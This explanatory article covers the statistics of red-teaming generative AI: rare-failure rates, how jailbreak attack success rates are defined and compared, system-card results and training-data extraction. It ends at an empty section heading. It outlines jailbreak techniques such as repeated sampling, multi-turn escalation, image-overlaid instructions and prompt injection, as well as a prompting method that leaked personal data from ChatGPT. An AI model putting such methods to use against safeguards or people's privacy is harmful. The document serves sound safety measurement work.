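# Statistical evidence from adversarial testing of rare failures in generative AI systems

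## What adversarial testing measures and why rare failures are hard to see

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it can fail and how often. Testers of generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound in response to a request (a prompt), usually send prompts and check the outputs for things the system should not produce. They may try to extract weapon-making instructions or private text from the training data, or check whether the model treats people differently according to their ethnicity or sex. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and policymakers treat the results as evidence about safety.

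The statistics matter most when failures are rare. Anyone who tries fifty prompts on a model that fails on one in five will soon see failures. A model that fails once in a million responses may pass every test its developer runs and still fail many times a day once the public uses it.

### Sampling and the basic terms

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each prompt defines a distribution over responses. A setting called temperature controls how often the model draws less likely tokens. Because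 each response is a new draw, a model may refuse the same prompt fifty times before answering it in full.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's response to the same harmful request changes between refusal, partial answer and compliance. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), 20 times each (four temperatures, five random seeds), and had another language model label every response. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Some of this variation came from mixing temperatures, but 13% to 24% of requests still changed label across five samples at the highest temperature. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to labelling errors. The models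 were small and the requests had no attack wrapped around them, so the percentages are weak evidence about a frontier model under attack. But for any model that samples its output, a single response to a prompt is only one draw from the responses it could give.

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chat assistant recommends too much of a common painkiller. A tester picks 300 questions at random from a log of users' painkiller questions, sends each one once, and gives the responses to a pharmacist. A *trial* is the unit the tester counts, here one question and its response. A *failure* is an output that the test's written rule counts as unacceptable, here one that recommends a daily dose above the maximum on the label. The *grader*, here the pharmacist, decides whether an output is a failure; a model can also do this job. The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial ends in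 a failure when its question is drawn at random from the log. In other tests, a trial may be a conversation or an attacker's whole search, so every report of a failure rate has to define its trial.

If the pharmacist finds three failures in 300 questions, the observed share is 1%, but the true failure rate remains unknown because another 300 questions might produce one failure or six. An *upper confidence bound* is a ceiling on the failure rate that the tester computes from the data. At 95% confidence, the method gives a ceiling below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. Here, the standard exact calculation gives a ceiling of about 2.6%. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, not the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 2.6% of the time.

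The bound also assumes that the grader's verdicts are all correct. When Larsen used a different grading model on the same model's responses, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 32% to 27%.

### Two sources of rarity

A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt rarely causes it. The *per-query failure probability* $p(x)$ distinguishes these cases. It is the probability that one fixed prompt $x$ yields a failure when the model is sampled again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The failure rate over a population of prompts is the average, $r = \mathbb{E}[p(x)]$, and very different models can have the same average.

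Two hypothetical models can both have a failure rate of one in 10,000 but fail in different ways. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each sample, whatever the prompt. A tester who sends 1,000 different prompts once each has about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure in either model, and cannot distinguish them by failure counts alone. If the tester instead samples each of ten prompts 1,000 times, the chance of seeing a failure is about 0.1% for model A, because the ten prompts almost certainly don't include one that triggers the failure, and about 63% for model B.

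The difference also matters after a tester finds a failure. In model A, the failing prompt fails on every attempt, so the developer can study it and perhaps block it. In model B, ten more attempts at the same prompt will almost certainly produce ten safe answers, and a hurried tester might dismiss the failure as a fluke. An attacker could still trigger it again by using a script to repeat the prompt many times.

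Real models mix the two patterns. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with small but non-zero probabilities, below 1%, including requests that the model refused on most attempts and sometimes answered usefully. They therefore keep two measures apart. *Behaviour frequency* is the fraction of prompts whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it registers prompts that fail routinely. *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one response:

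$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr)$$

With a threshold of 1%, model B has a behaviour frequency of zero, yet its aggregate risk over 10,000 prompts is 63%. Subject matter also seems to affect how often labels are unstable. In an exploratory breakdown, Larsen found that 89% of 112 requests involving copyright had unstable labels (fewer than 16 of 20 samples agreeing), compared with none of 15 requests about self-harm. The categories came from keyword matching and the self-harm group is tiny, but the direction of the difference makes sense, because a model's responses vary where its training left the boundary unclear.

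### The problem of scale

Jones and colleagues estimate that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions of prompts a day. At a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces about 1,000 failures a day. A test of 1,000 prompts from the same population has an expected 0.001 failures and a 99.9% chance of showing none. The table gives figures for other rates.

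| Failure rate | Failures per day at a billion requests | Chance that 1,000 trials show none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of observing even one failure at the one-in-a-million rate, a tester needs about three million trials. If 1,000 trials produce no failures, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, which at this volume is consistent with as many as three million failures a day. Such a result is evidence only against failure rates far higher than the ones that worry a large developer.

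Safety training makes failures rarer and therefore harder to measure. Dorman and colleagues point out that undesirable outputs are often common in freshly trained models, and that later training and guardrails push them into the tail of the distribution. Direct sampling will then almost certainly give an estimate of zero for their probability.

Testers can avoid some of this problem by choosing prompts that are likely to fail. Suppose that attack prompts succeed once in 200 tries and make up one in 5,000 of the requests that real users send. If no other requests fail, the overall failure rate is again one in a million, but 1,000 attack prompts will produce about five failures. However, one in 200 is the rate among attack prompts only. Converting it to a rate among all requests requires knowing the share of attacks in real traffic, which the test does not measure, and assumes that the tester's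 attacks resemble those of real attackers.

Other methods can also estimate very low failure rates, but they require their own assumptions. Jones and colleagues, for example, extrapolate from the most failure-prone test prompts to a larger deployment.

### Finding, estimating and comparing

People run adversarial tests to find a failure, estimate a failure rate, or compare two systems, and they often report one of these results as though it were another.

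Finding a failure shows only that it can happen, and one reproduced example is enough if the tester has kept the prompt, the settings and the output. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when Microsoft's testers laid the same kind of instruction over an image. This result is useful even without a failure rate because it shows the developer where the weakness is. The paper also distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms that are already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones.

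A single failure found through adversarial testing is weak evidence of the failure rate. If a tester adapts each prompt to the last reply and stops at the first failure, on attempt 400, the result is not a measured rate of one in 400. The number depends as much on the tester's skill and decision to stop as on the model. Estimating the rate requires drawing trials by a stated method from a stated population and counting all of them, including those in which nothing went wrong.

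Comparing attacks requires still more. Comparisons usually rely on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set on which an attack succeeds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a new attack that scores 0.65 where an older one scores 0.40. The new attack scored higher in that experiment. Claiming that it works better in general requires an inference to requests nobody tested, and calling it superior also assumes that ASR is the right thing to care about. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a careless comparison of this kind to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one, a mismatch that no sample size can correct.

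Their analogy closely matches what happens when attacks differ in the number of attempts. If every attempt at every request succeeds with probability 1%, an attack that tries each request once has an expected attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, while one that tries each request 100 times has an expected ASR of 63%. To compare two ASRs, Chouldechova and colleagues therefore require that the quantities the ASRs are meant to measure be comparable in meaning, and that each ASR be a valid measure of its quantity.

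The instructions given to attackers can change the attack success rate. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacking model and the attack algorithm fixed and varied only the instructions. They used 45 versions in 22,500 attacks on five openly available models. Instructions that contained examples were associated with higher success rates, and explicit definitions of harm with lower ones. The attackers were language models, so human testers may respond differently, but a difference between two published attack success rates could come from the wording of the instructions.

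### How red teaming came to AI

Some of this confusion of aims has a historical cause. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, using teams that played the attacker against classified systems. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, include the Catholic Church's devil's advocate and the hackers whom companies began to hire as security staff among its other precursors.

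Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In 2022 DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its model. In August 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted a public red-teaming event with models from eight developers. That October a US executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities".

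A war game or a staged break-in succeeds if it exposes a weakness that the planners missed, and failure rates hardly matter. AI developers inherited this practice of looking for weaknesses and, as Chouldechova and colleagues observe, increasingly use it to produce numbers.

The term "red-teaming" covers very different activities. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, mostly by companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreed definition. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so a team can collect many failures and still leave the harder kinds untested. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with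 harms the survey classified as uncontroversial, such as leaks of private data.

Red-teaming still varies widely. In their 2026 study of red-teaming instructions, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differ along thirteen dimensions. Some include no definition of a harmful response. Knowing only that a company has red-teamed its model therefore tells a reader almost nothing about how often the model fails.

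A reader can work out what a result means from the answers to four questions. The questions draw on the success criteria, goals and conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify. They also draw on the scheme of Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the person who causes the failure may be an attacker or an ordinary user with no bad intent.

| Question | Why the answer changes the result | Answer in the painkiller example |
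|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure? | A looser rule or a different grader gives a different count from the same outputs. | A stated daily dose above the label's maximum, as judged by a pharmacist |
| Who is trying to cause it? | An attacker with many attempts meets failures that an ordinary user almost never would. | Nobody; users ask in good faith |
| What is one trial? | A rate per response can be tiny while the rate per campaign is close to one. | One question, sent once, with its response |
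| Which population do the trials represent? | A rate among attack prompts is not a rate among all requests. | Questions about painkillers in the company's log |

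## Defining a jailbreak test

Jailbreaking means getting a model to give help that its safeguards should withhold, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. The safeguards include the model's training to refuse and any separate filters the developer runs on prompts and outputs. A jailbreak test usually tries one or more attacks on each harmful request in a list and reports the attack success rate (ASR). As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the ASR counts requests rather than attacks, so a request may count as a full success even if 99 attacks on it failed and one worked.

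Before starting a jailbreak test, the tester has to choose the requests, the attacker, the form of the conversation, the model's settings, the filters and the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. Some of these choices can change the attack success rate (ASR) by more than the difference between two models.

### The choices behind the number

A jailbreak test needs requests that the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written in 2024 to break the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them. Many were ordinary questions, for example about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if the model had answered it, seven were borderline, and two were harmless.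 Chu and colleagues had reported an attack success rate above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models, and took this as a sign that the company's ban was not working. But a model that answers harmless questions is behaving correctly, so much of that 80% reflects the choice of requests.

The attacker may be a person or a program. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) lists hand-written prompts and automated prompt optimisation among the attacks of the past three years. Some attackers develop an attack on the target model, while others develop it on a different model and then transfer it. Ordinary users see little more than the model's replies, but in much of the internal red-teaming described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers had access to the model's private reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards. OpenAI says this made weaknesses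 easier to find. The tester also has to state how many attempts the attacker gets at each request and whether one success is enough.

In a *single-turn* test, the attacker sends one prompt and the grader judges one response. In a *multi-turn* test, the attacker reads each reply and adapts, perhaps by rewording a refused request or by escalating gradually. A multi-turn test can count either each conversation or each attempt within it as one trial, and the two counts give different rates.

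The result can change with the filters and with settings such as the temperature, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and whether the model reasons before it answers. A test of the model alone measures how well its training holds up, while a test of the model with its filters measures what an attacker could get out of the finished product. Both tests are useful, but the attack success rate (ASR) for the model alone will usually overstate the risk from the product.

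Finally, the tester needs a rule for success. The crudest rule counts every response that is not a refusal, including confident answers that would help nobody. For its multi-turn tests, OpenAI instead scores responses on whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harm. The tester also needs to measure how often the model answers harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero under any rule. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

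### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues gather these choices into a *threat model*, a term from computer security for a statement of what an attacker wants and can do. Theirs has three parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C})$$

The success criterion $s(R;P)$ equals 1 if response $R$ to request $P$ gives the kind of help that the safeguards should withhold, and 0 otherwise. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the harmful requests that the test is meant to represent. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

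The threat model and a rule for combining several attempts into one verdict together define a true attack success probability, $\alpha$. Testers can't observe $\alpha$ because they can't send every request in $\mathcal{D}$ and have no perfect judge to apply $s$. Instead, they send a finite list of requests and use a grader, and the resulting ASR estimates $\alpha$.

In these terms, their two conditions for comparing ASRs are that the two values of $\alpha$ must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and that each ASR must soundly estimate its own $\alpha$ (*measurement validity*).

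One of their examples comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who introduced an attack called Generation Exploitation. It reportedly succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, compared with 31% for GCG, a well-known automated prompt-optimisation attack. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective, but they had drawn only one response to each prompt optimised by GCG. For their own attack, they drew 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. They then used a scoring model to pick the most promising response and counted the request as a success if the grader accepted it.

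Ignoring the differences between the settings and the small errors of the scoring model, and writing $p(P)$ for the chance that one response to request $P$ succeeds, the two experiments estimate different quantities:

$$\alpha_{1} = \mathbb{E}[p(P)], \qquad \alpha_{392} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1-(1-p(P))^{392}\bigr]$$

A request with a 1% chance of success per response contributes 1% to the first average and 98% to the second. An attack could therefore easily beat GCG just by making more attempts, so the figures of 89% and 31% do not show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, drawn from the 500 versions of each prompt it produces while optimising.

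They also checked what caused the high attack success rate (ASR). On the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, they drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. When an attack counted as successful if at least one of the 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature.

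An example shows how both can be true. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the ASR is 20% with either one attempt or 49. If every request instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the ASR is still 20% with one attempt but almost 100% with 49. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 partway from the first pattern to the second. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but more requests had at least a small chance, so more of them succeeded over repeated attempts.

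Repeated attempts can also make elaborate attacks look more effective than they are. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but sent the plain requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack in the original study had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The graders were not identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and some of the requests were harmless to begin with. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so its rates don't indicate how current models would perform. But repeated attempts can raise the measured success rate of any model that samples its responses. Anyone who reports that a new attack works within 50 attempts should therefore first show that it beats 50 attempts at the plain request.

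Even when two tests are meant to measure the same quantity, they may measure it badly. The list of requests may include some harmless ones, as Chu and colleagues' did, or the grader may make more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's.

### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

The choice between single-turn and multi-turn testing can reverse a ranking of models. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models for Cisco, the networking and security company. Each model received the same 2,006 single-turn prompts, 30,090 in total. The multi-turn tests had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 97 conversations per model. The table shows nine of the models.

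| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off have almost the same attack success rate in the single-turn test, about 34%. In the multi-turn test, Grok has the highest rate of all 15 models and Nova 2 Lite the lowest. On single-turn results alone, Nova 2 Lite would rank fourth from the bottom.

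Cisco has a commercial interest in such weaknesses. In a conference presentation, it promoted its own automated red-teaming framework and its work on protections for AI systems (Cisco, 2026). This is a reason to look closely at the study's design, which Conley and Chang describe in some detail.

Cisco's researchers tested base models without the filters and system prompts of a finished product. They chose the prompts partly because they were likely to succeed, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often such failures happen in the real world. The success labels came from Cisco's own pipeline and were not rechecked for the study. In the multi-turn test, each trial is one attack within a conversation, and conversations averaged 4.8 attacks, so the attack success rate (ASR) does not give the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeds. With about 466 attacks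 per model, an ASR near 13% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and more if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together. Eight of the models, including all five from Anthropic, have ASRs between 8% and 16%, and much of their order could be due to chance.

For Amazon's three Nova models, the share of requests that succeeded was 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. If both tests had used the same requests, and every multi-turn attacker had opened with the single-turn prompt, further turns could only have raised that share. The difference between the two columns therefore can't be read as the effect of letting the attacker continue, though the trade press read it that way. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, for example, describes GPT-5.4 as jumping "roughly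 ninefold under iterative pressure".

The tests must therefore differ in something besides the number of turns, possibly subject matter. Conley and Chang name hate speech, profanity and specialised advice as the weakest content types in the single-turn test, while the multi-turn categories they name include murder, forest exploitation and prompt extraction. Subject matter has a large effect on the ASR: across all 15 models, 61% of 75 multi-turn attacks about murder succeeded, compared with 4% of 54 about bomb threats. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two columns estimate different quantities, and the ninefold rise has no single cause.

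Comparing models within a column is sounder, especially in the single-turn test, where every model faced the same prompts. The criticism also does not undermine the change in ranking between the two tests, because that change requires only that the tests measure different things. A low single-turn ASR is therefore not evidence of a low multi-turn ASR.

In the study's clearest comparison, turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn ASR from 88% to 43% and its single-turn ASR from 34% to 24% with the same test procedure. A published ASR for "Grok 4.1 Fast" that omitted this setting could be wrong by a factor of two for some users. Chang told Help Net Security that filters "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". This is plausible, but the study did not test filters, so how much they would reduce any of these rates is unknown.

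### What current system cards state

Developers usually publish their own jailbreak results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, describes three kinds of jailbreak test.

| | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attackers | Red-teaming of the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Attacker models told to jailbreak earlier GPT models | Multi-turn attackers based on internal red-team exercises | OpenAI's red team and four outside companies |
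| Attempts | A fixed set of prompts | A budget of $n$ attempts | Known attacks, variations on them and searches for new ones |
| Production filters | Off | Off | On |
| Result | Share of attacks refused, with a 95% interval | Share of cases with no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts | Jailbreaks found, and whether they carry over to other tasks |

The card includes most of the choices that determine the number, so readers can avoid the obvious mistakes. For example, the refusal rate on fixed prompts is not comparable with the score at a budget of $n$ attempts, where a failure on any attempt counts against the model. Neither result describes the finished product, because OpenAI ran both tests without the extra safeguards. The card gives the subjects of the fixed prompts (biology, violence and cybersecurity) but not the prompts themselves, so outsiders cannot check them as Chouldechova and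 colleagues checked Chu and colleagues' list.

The card reports a result for indirect prompt injection, a related kind of attack in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used 1,810 of them on Astra with safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. Though short, this statement specifies the number of attempts, the source of the attacks and the state of the safeguards.

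Jailbreak results from different companies are hard to compare. VentureBeat's analysis of two older system cards found that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 relied on success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported resistance to attempted jailbreaks. Both measures are legitimate, but comparing one with the other doesn't show which model is safer.

### Tracking one system with a frozen test

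Attack success rates (ASRs) can still be useful despite the many ways a comparison can go wrong, and Chouldechova and colleagues do not dismiss them. Their argument implies that if a developer runs two versions of a model through the same requests, attacks, number of attempts, settings and filters, and uses the same grader, both ASRs estimate the same kind of quantity. A clear fall then means that the newer version resists those attacks better. The ASRs themselves may still be wrong, but the direction of the change will be right if the grader does better than chance and its error rates stay constant.

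Conley and Chang propose that a developer hold back a release for review if the ASR rises by more than three percentage points on any of the three most successful prompt types or the three weakest content types. They chose three points because the widest margin of error for any model in their single-turn test was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts. A single prompt type covers only some of them, so its margin is wider and the rule would sometimes trigger by chance.

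A frozen test also becomes less informative over time. Once developers train their models to resist its attacks, the ASR falls even if new attacks work as well as before. OpenAI tries to detect this by drawing half of its fixed prompts from an attacker that it did not use to produce training data. A low ASR on that half is evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

The fixed prompts have a second problem, which the held-out attacker doesn't remove. They all came from attackers told to defeat earlier GPT models, so they include attacks that suit those models' weaknesses. OpenAI calls the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "expected" for this reason. Astra might do better on these prompts even if an attacker starting afresh would find it just as easy to break. In a separate account of its preparations for the release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5%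 of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company built that set in the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. The adaptive attackers provide a better check because they can respond to the model they are attacking.

Known attacks are still useful as regression tests, which check that old weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes running such tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A pass means that those particular weaknesses remain fixed, and a failure is informative no matter how old the attack is.

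A jailbreak test eventually has to change. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that it updated the suite behind its multi-turn evaluations to keep up with new forms of attack. Comparing a new model with an old one then requires running both on the new test, rather than copying the old model's score from an earlier report. OpenAI includes earlier models in its new tables and warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and data sets change.

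Recording every attempt with its settings, response and verdict makes later comparisons much easier. Others can then recalculate a best-of-50 ASR as a one-attempt ASR, or apply a different grader to the old responses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often defined their ASRs ambiguously and left the calculation out of their released code. The researchers had to run new experiments because the earlier studies' logs lacked the detail needed to correct the comparisons.

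## Testing whether a model reveals its training data

Language models sometimes repeat their training text word for word. This may infringe copyright if the text comes from a novel, or reveal a phone number if it comes from an email signature. Grading looks easier than in a jailbreak test because a program can compare the output with the original. But researchers report results with different denominators, and a model can contain memorized text that a particular test doesn't elicit.

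*Memorization* means that training has encoded a specific passage in the model's weights, so that the model gives the passage an unusually high probability. *Extraction* means prompting the model to output a memorized passage. A model can memorize only passages in its training data, and it memorizes only some of them. Extracting a passage is evidence that the model memorized it, but failing to extract it is very weak evidence that the model did not, because some memorized passages may not come out reliably under any prompt.

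### Testers with and without the training text

A tester who has the training text can split a passage in two, send the model the first part and check whether it continues with the second. Researchers call this *discoverable extraction*. They usually take 100 tokens, send the first 50, and count a success only if the model produces the other 50 (about 38 words) exactly. Each passage is one trial, and the result is the share of passages the model completes.

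An outsider who doesn't know a model's training data has to find prompts that make the model reproduce it, then recognize it in the output. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, automated both steps. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated a billion tokens from each. Because these models' training data is public, the researchers could search it for any run of 50 tokens that also appeared in the output. They had found that newly published news articles, apart from direct quotations, shared no run longer than 25 tokens with a large training set, and they doubled that length to be safe. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the generated tokens belonged to memorized sequences.

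The results for one of these models, GPT-Neo 6B, show how much the denominator matters. In the outsider's test, 0.22% of its generated tokens belonged to memorized sequences. The model completed 30.1% of a separate set of 16,647 training passages when prompted with their beginnings. When the researchers generated several hundred billion tokens without those beginnings, the output contained 14.5% of the same passages. The set also seems to contain an unusual amount of memorized text, since Nasr and colleagues put the usual rate of discoverable memorization at roughly 1% of the training data.

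The two tests also found different passages. Only about 35% of the passages that the model could complete appeared in the outsider's output, which also contained 618 passages that the model had failed to complete. A developer who tests only completions will therefore miss some text that outsiders can get.

The share of generated tokens that are memorized can also mislead, because a model that repeats one memorized paragraph thousands of times gets a high rate while revealing almost none of its training data. Nasr and colleagues therefore counted unique memorized 50-token sequences as well, and found between about 365,000 and 2.9 million per model.

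If the tester has the training text, a null result means that the model did not complete the tested passages from their openings under the settings used. An outsider without the training text may get a null result because the prompts failed to bring out memorized text, or because the model output training text that is missing from the outsider's reference collection.

### Extraction as a probability

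The usual completion test uses greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token, as at temperature zero), so each passage gets one deterministic completion and a yes-or-no result. But users normally get sampled responses and can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an attacker would need to extract a passage (*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, 2024).

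Let $q$ be the probability that one sampled response reproduces the passage. This is the per-query failure probability, with reproducing the passage as the failure. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

To make this chance at least $p$, the attacker needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

If a model has a probability $q = 0.001$ of reproducing a passage on each independent attempt, about 693 attempts give an even chance of seeing the passage at least once, and about 2,302 give a 90% chance. Hayes and colleagues call a passage $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ attempts reproduce it with probability at least $p$. They let the tester choose $n$ and $p$, because a developer might tolerate a risk for a stock phrase that would be unacceptable for a credit card number. An attacker may also be able to check independently which response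 contains the real card number, so one success among hundreds of attempts can be enough.

A greedy test records a 50-token passage as not extracted if, at any position, another token is even slightly more likely than the correct one. Hayes and colleagues show this happening with Pythia 12B, an open model. Greedy decoding reproduced 36 tokens of a passage, then chose a wrong token because the correct one was only the second most likely. Sampling reproduced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so six attempts would have about a 65% chance of revealing it.

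Greedy decoding can also overstate how often a model reveals a passage. Suppose that the correct token has a probability of 87% at each of the 50 positions. It is always the most likely token, so greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, yet $q = 0.87^{50}$ is only about 0.001. An ordinary user would need about 1,000 attempts on average to obtain the passage.

Both errors appear in their measurements on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data. For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' test passages, while repeated sampling extracted 9.04% with enough attempts. However, when a passage counted only if it had at least an even chance of appearing, sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy rate. The choice of method also changed which model had the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo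 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under repeated sampling for any number of attempts.

A tester with access to token probabilities can calculate $q$ without waiting for the passage to appear. If the beginning of the passage is $x$ and the rest consists of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{50}$, then

$$q=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\Pr(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The tester runs the complete passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each correct token given the tokens before it, and multiplies these probabilities. If the software samples only from the 40 most likely tokens, as in these experiments, the tester first sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining 40 to sum to one. Hayes and colleagues checked the calculation on 250 passages by generating 1,000 responses to each, and the observed frequencies matched the calculated probabilities.

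This calculation removes the usual problem with rare failures, because a probability of one in a billion takes no longer to compute than one in two. But it gives the probability of only one exact passage after one particular prompt. The same text might be more likely after another prompt, and a copy that differs by one comma doesn't count. Commercial services typically return text without token probabilities, so an outsider usually can't do the calculation and has to keep sampling until the passage appears.

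### A null result on ChatGPT

Outsiders also have to recognize training text without a copy of the training data. For models whose developers kept their data private, Nasr and colleagues assembled nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for matches. A long match is good evidence of memorization, but the search would miss text leaked from private sources, so this method gives a lower bound on how much training text a model reveals.

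In 2023, they used it on the model then behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to sequences in their web text, the lowest rate of any model they had tested. A related OpenAI model without the full chat training had a rate of 0.85%. This difference suggested, but did not prove, that chat training had stopped the leaks.

The researchers then found a prompting method that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chat assistant and produce text resembling a web page. With this method, ChatGPT output training data about 150 times as often as before. Using $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 unique passages, including personal details of dozens of people. The first test had measured how well one attack worked and gave little evidence of how much the model had memorized. The new attack is now only of historical interest, because it worked on no other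 production model they tried.

Nasr and colleagues also estimated how much memorized text the open models had not yet output. They used the Good-Turing method, which predicts the chance of seeing something new from how often each item has already appeared. The method also applies to unseen types of failure. After a billion tokens, GPT-Neo 6B had output 591,475 unique memorized sequences, and the researchers estimated its total at about 3.6 million. When they generated 500 times as much text, they found over 30 million, more than eight times the estimate. They treat such estimates as lower bounds.

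Early counts can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1.4B revealed more unique text than GPT-Neo 6B at first, but it repeated itself more and more, and GPT-Neo overtook it as the number of queries grew.

### Extracting whole books

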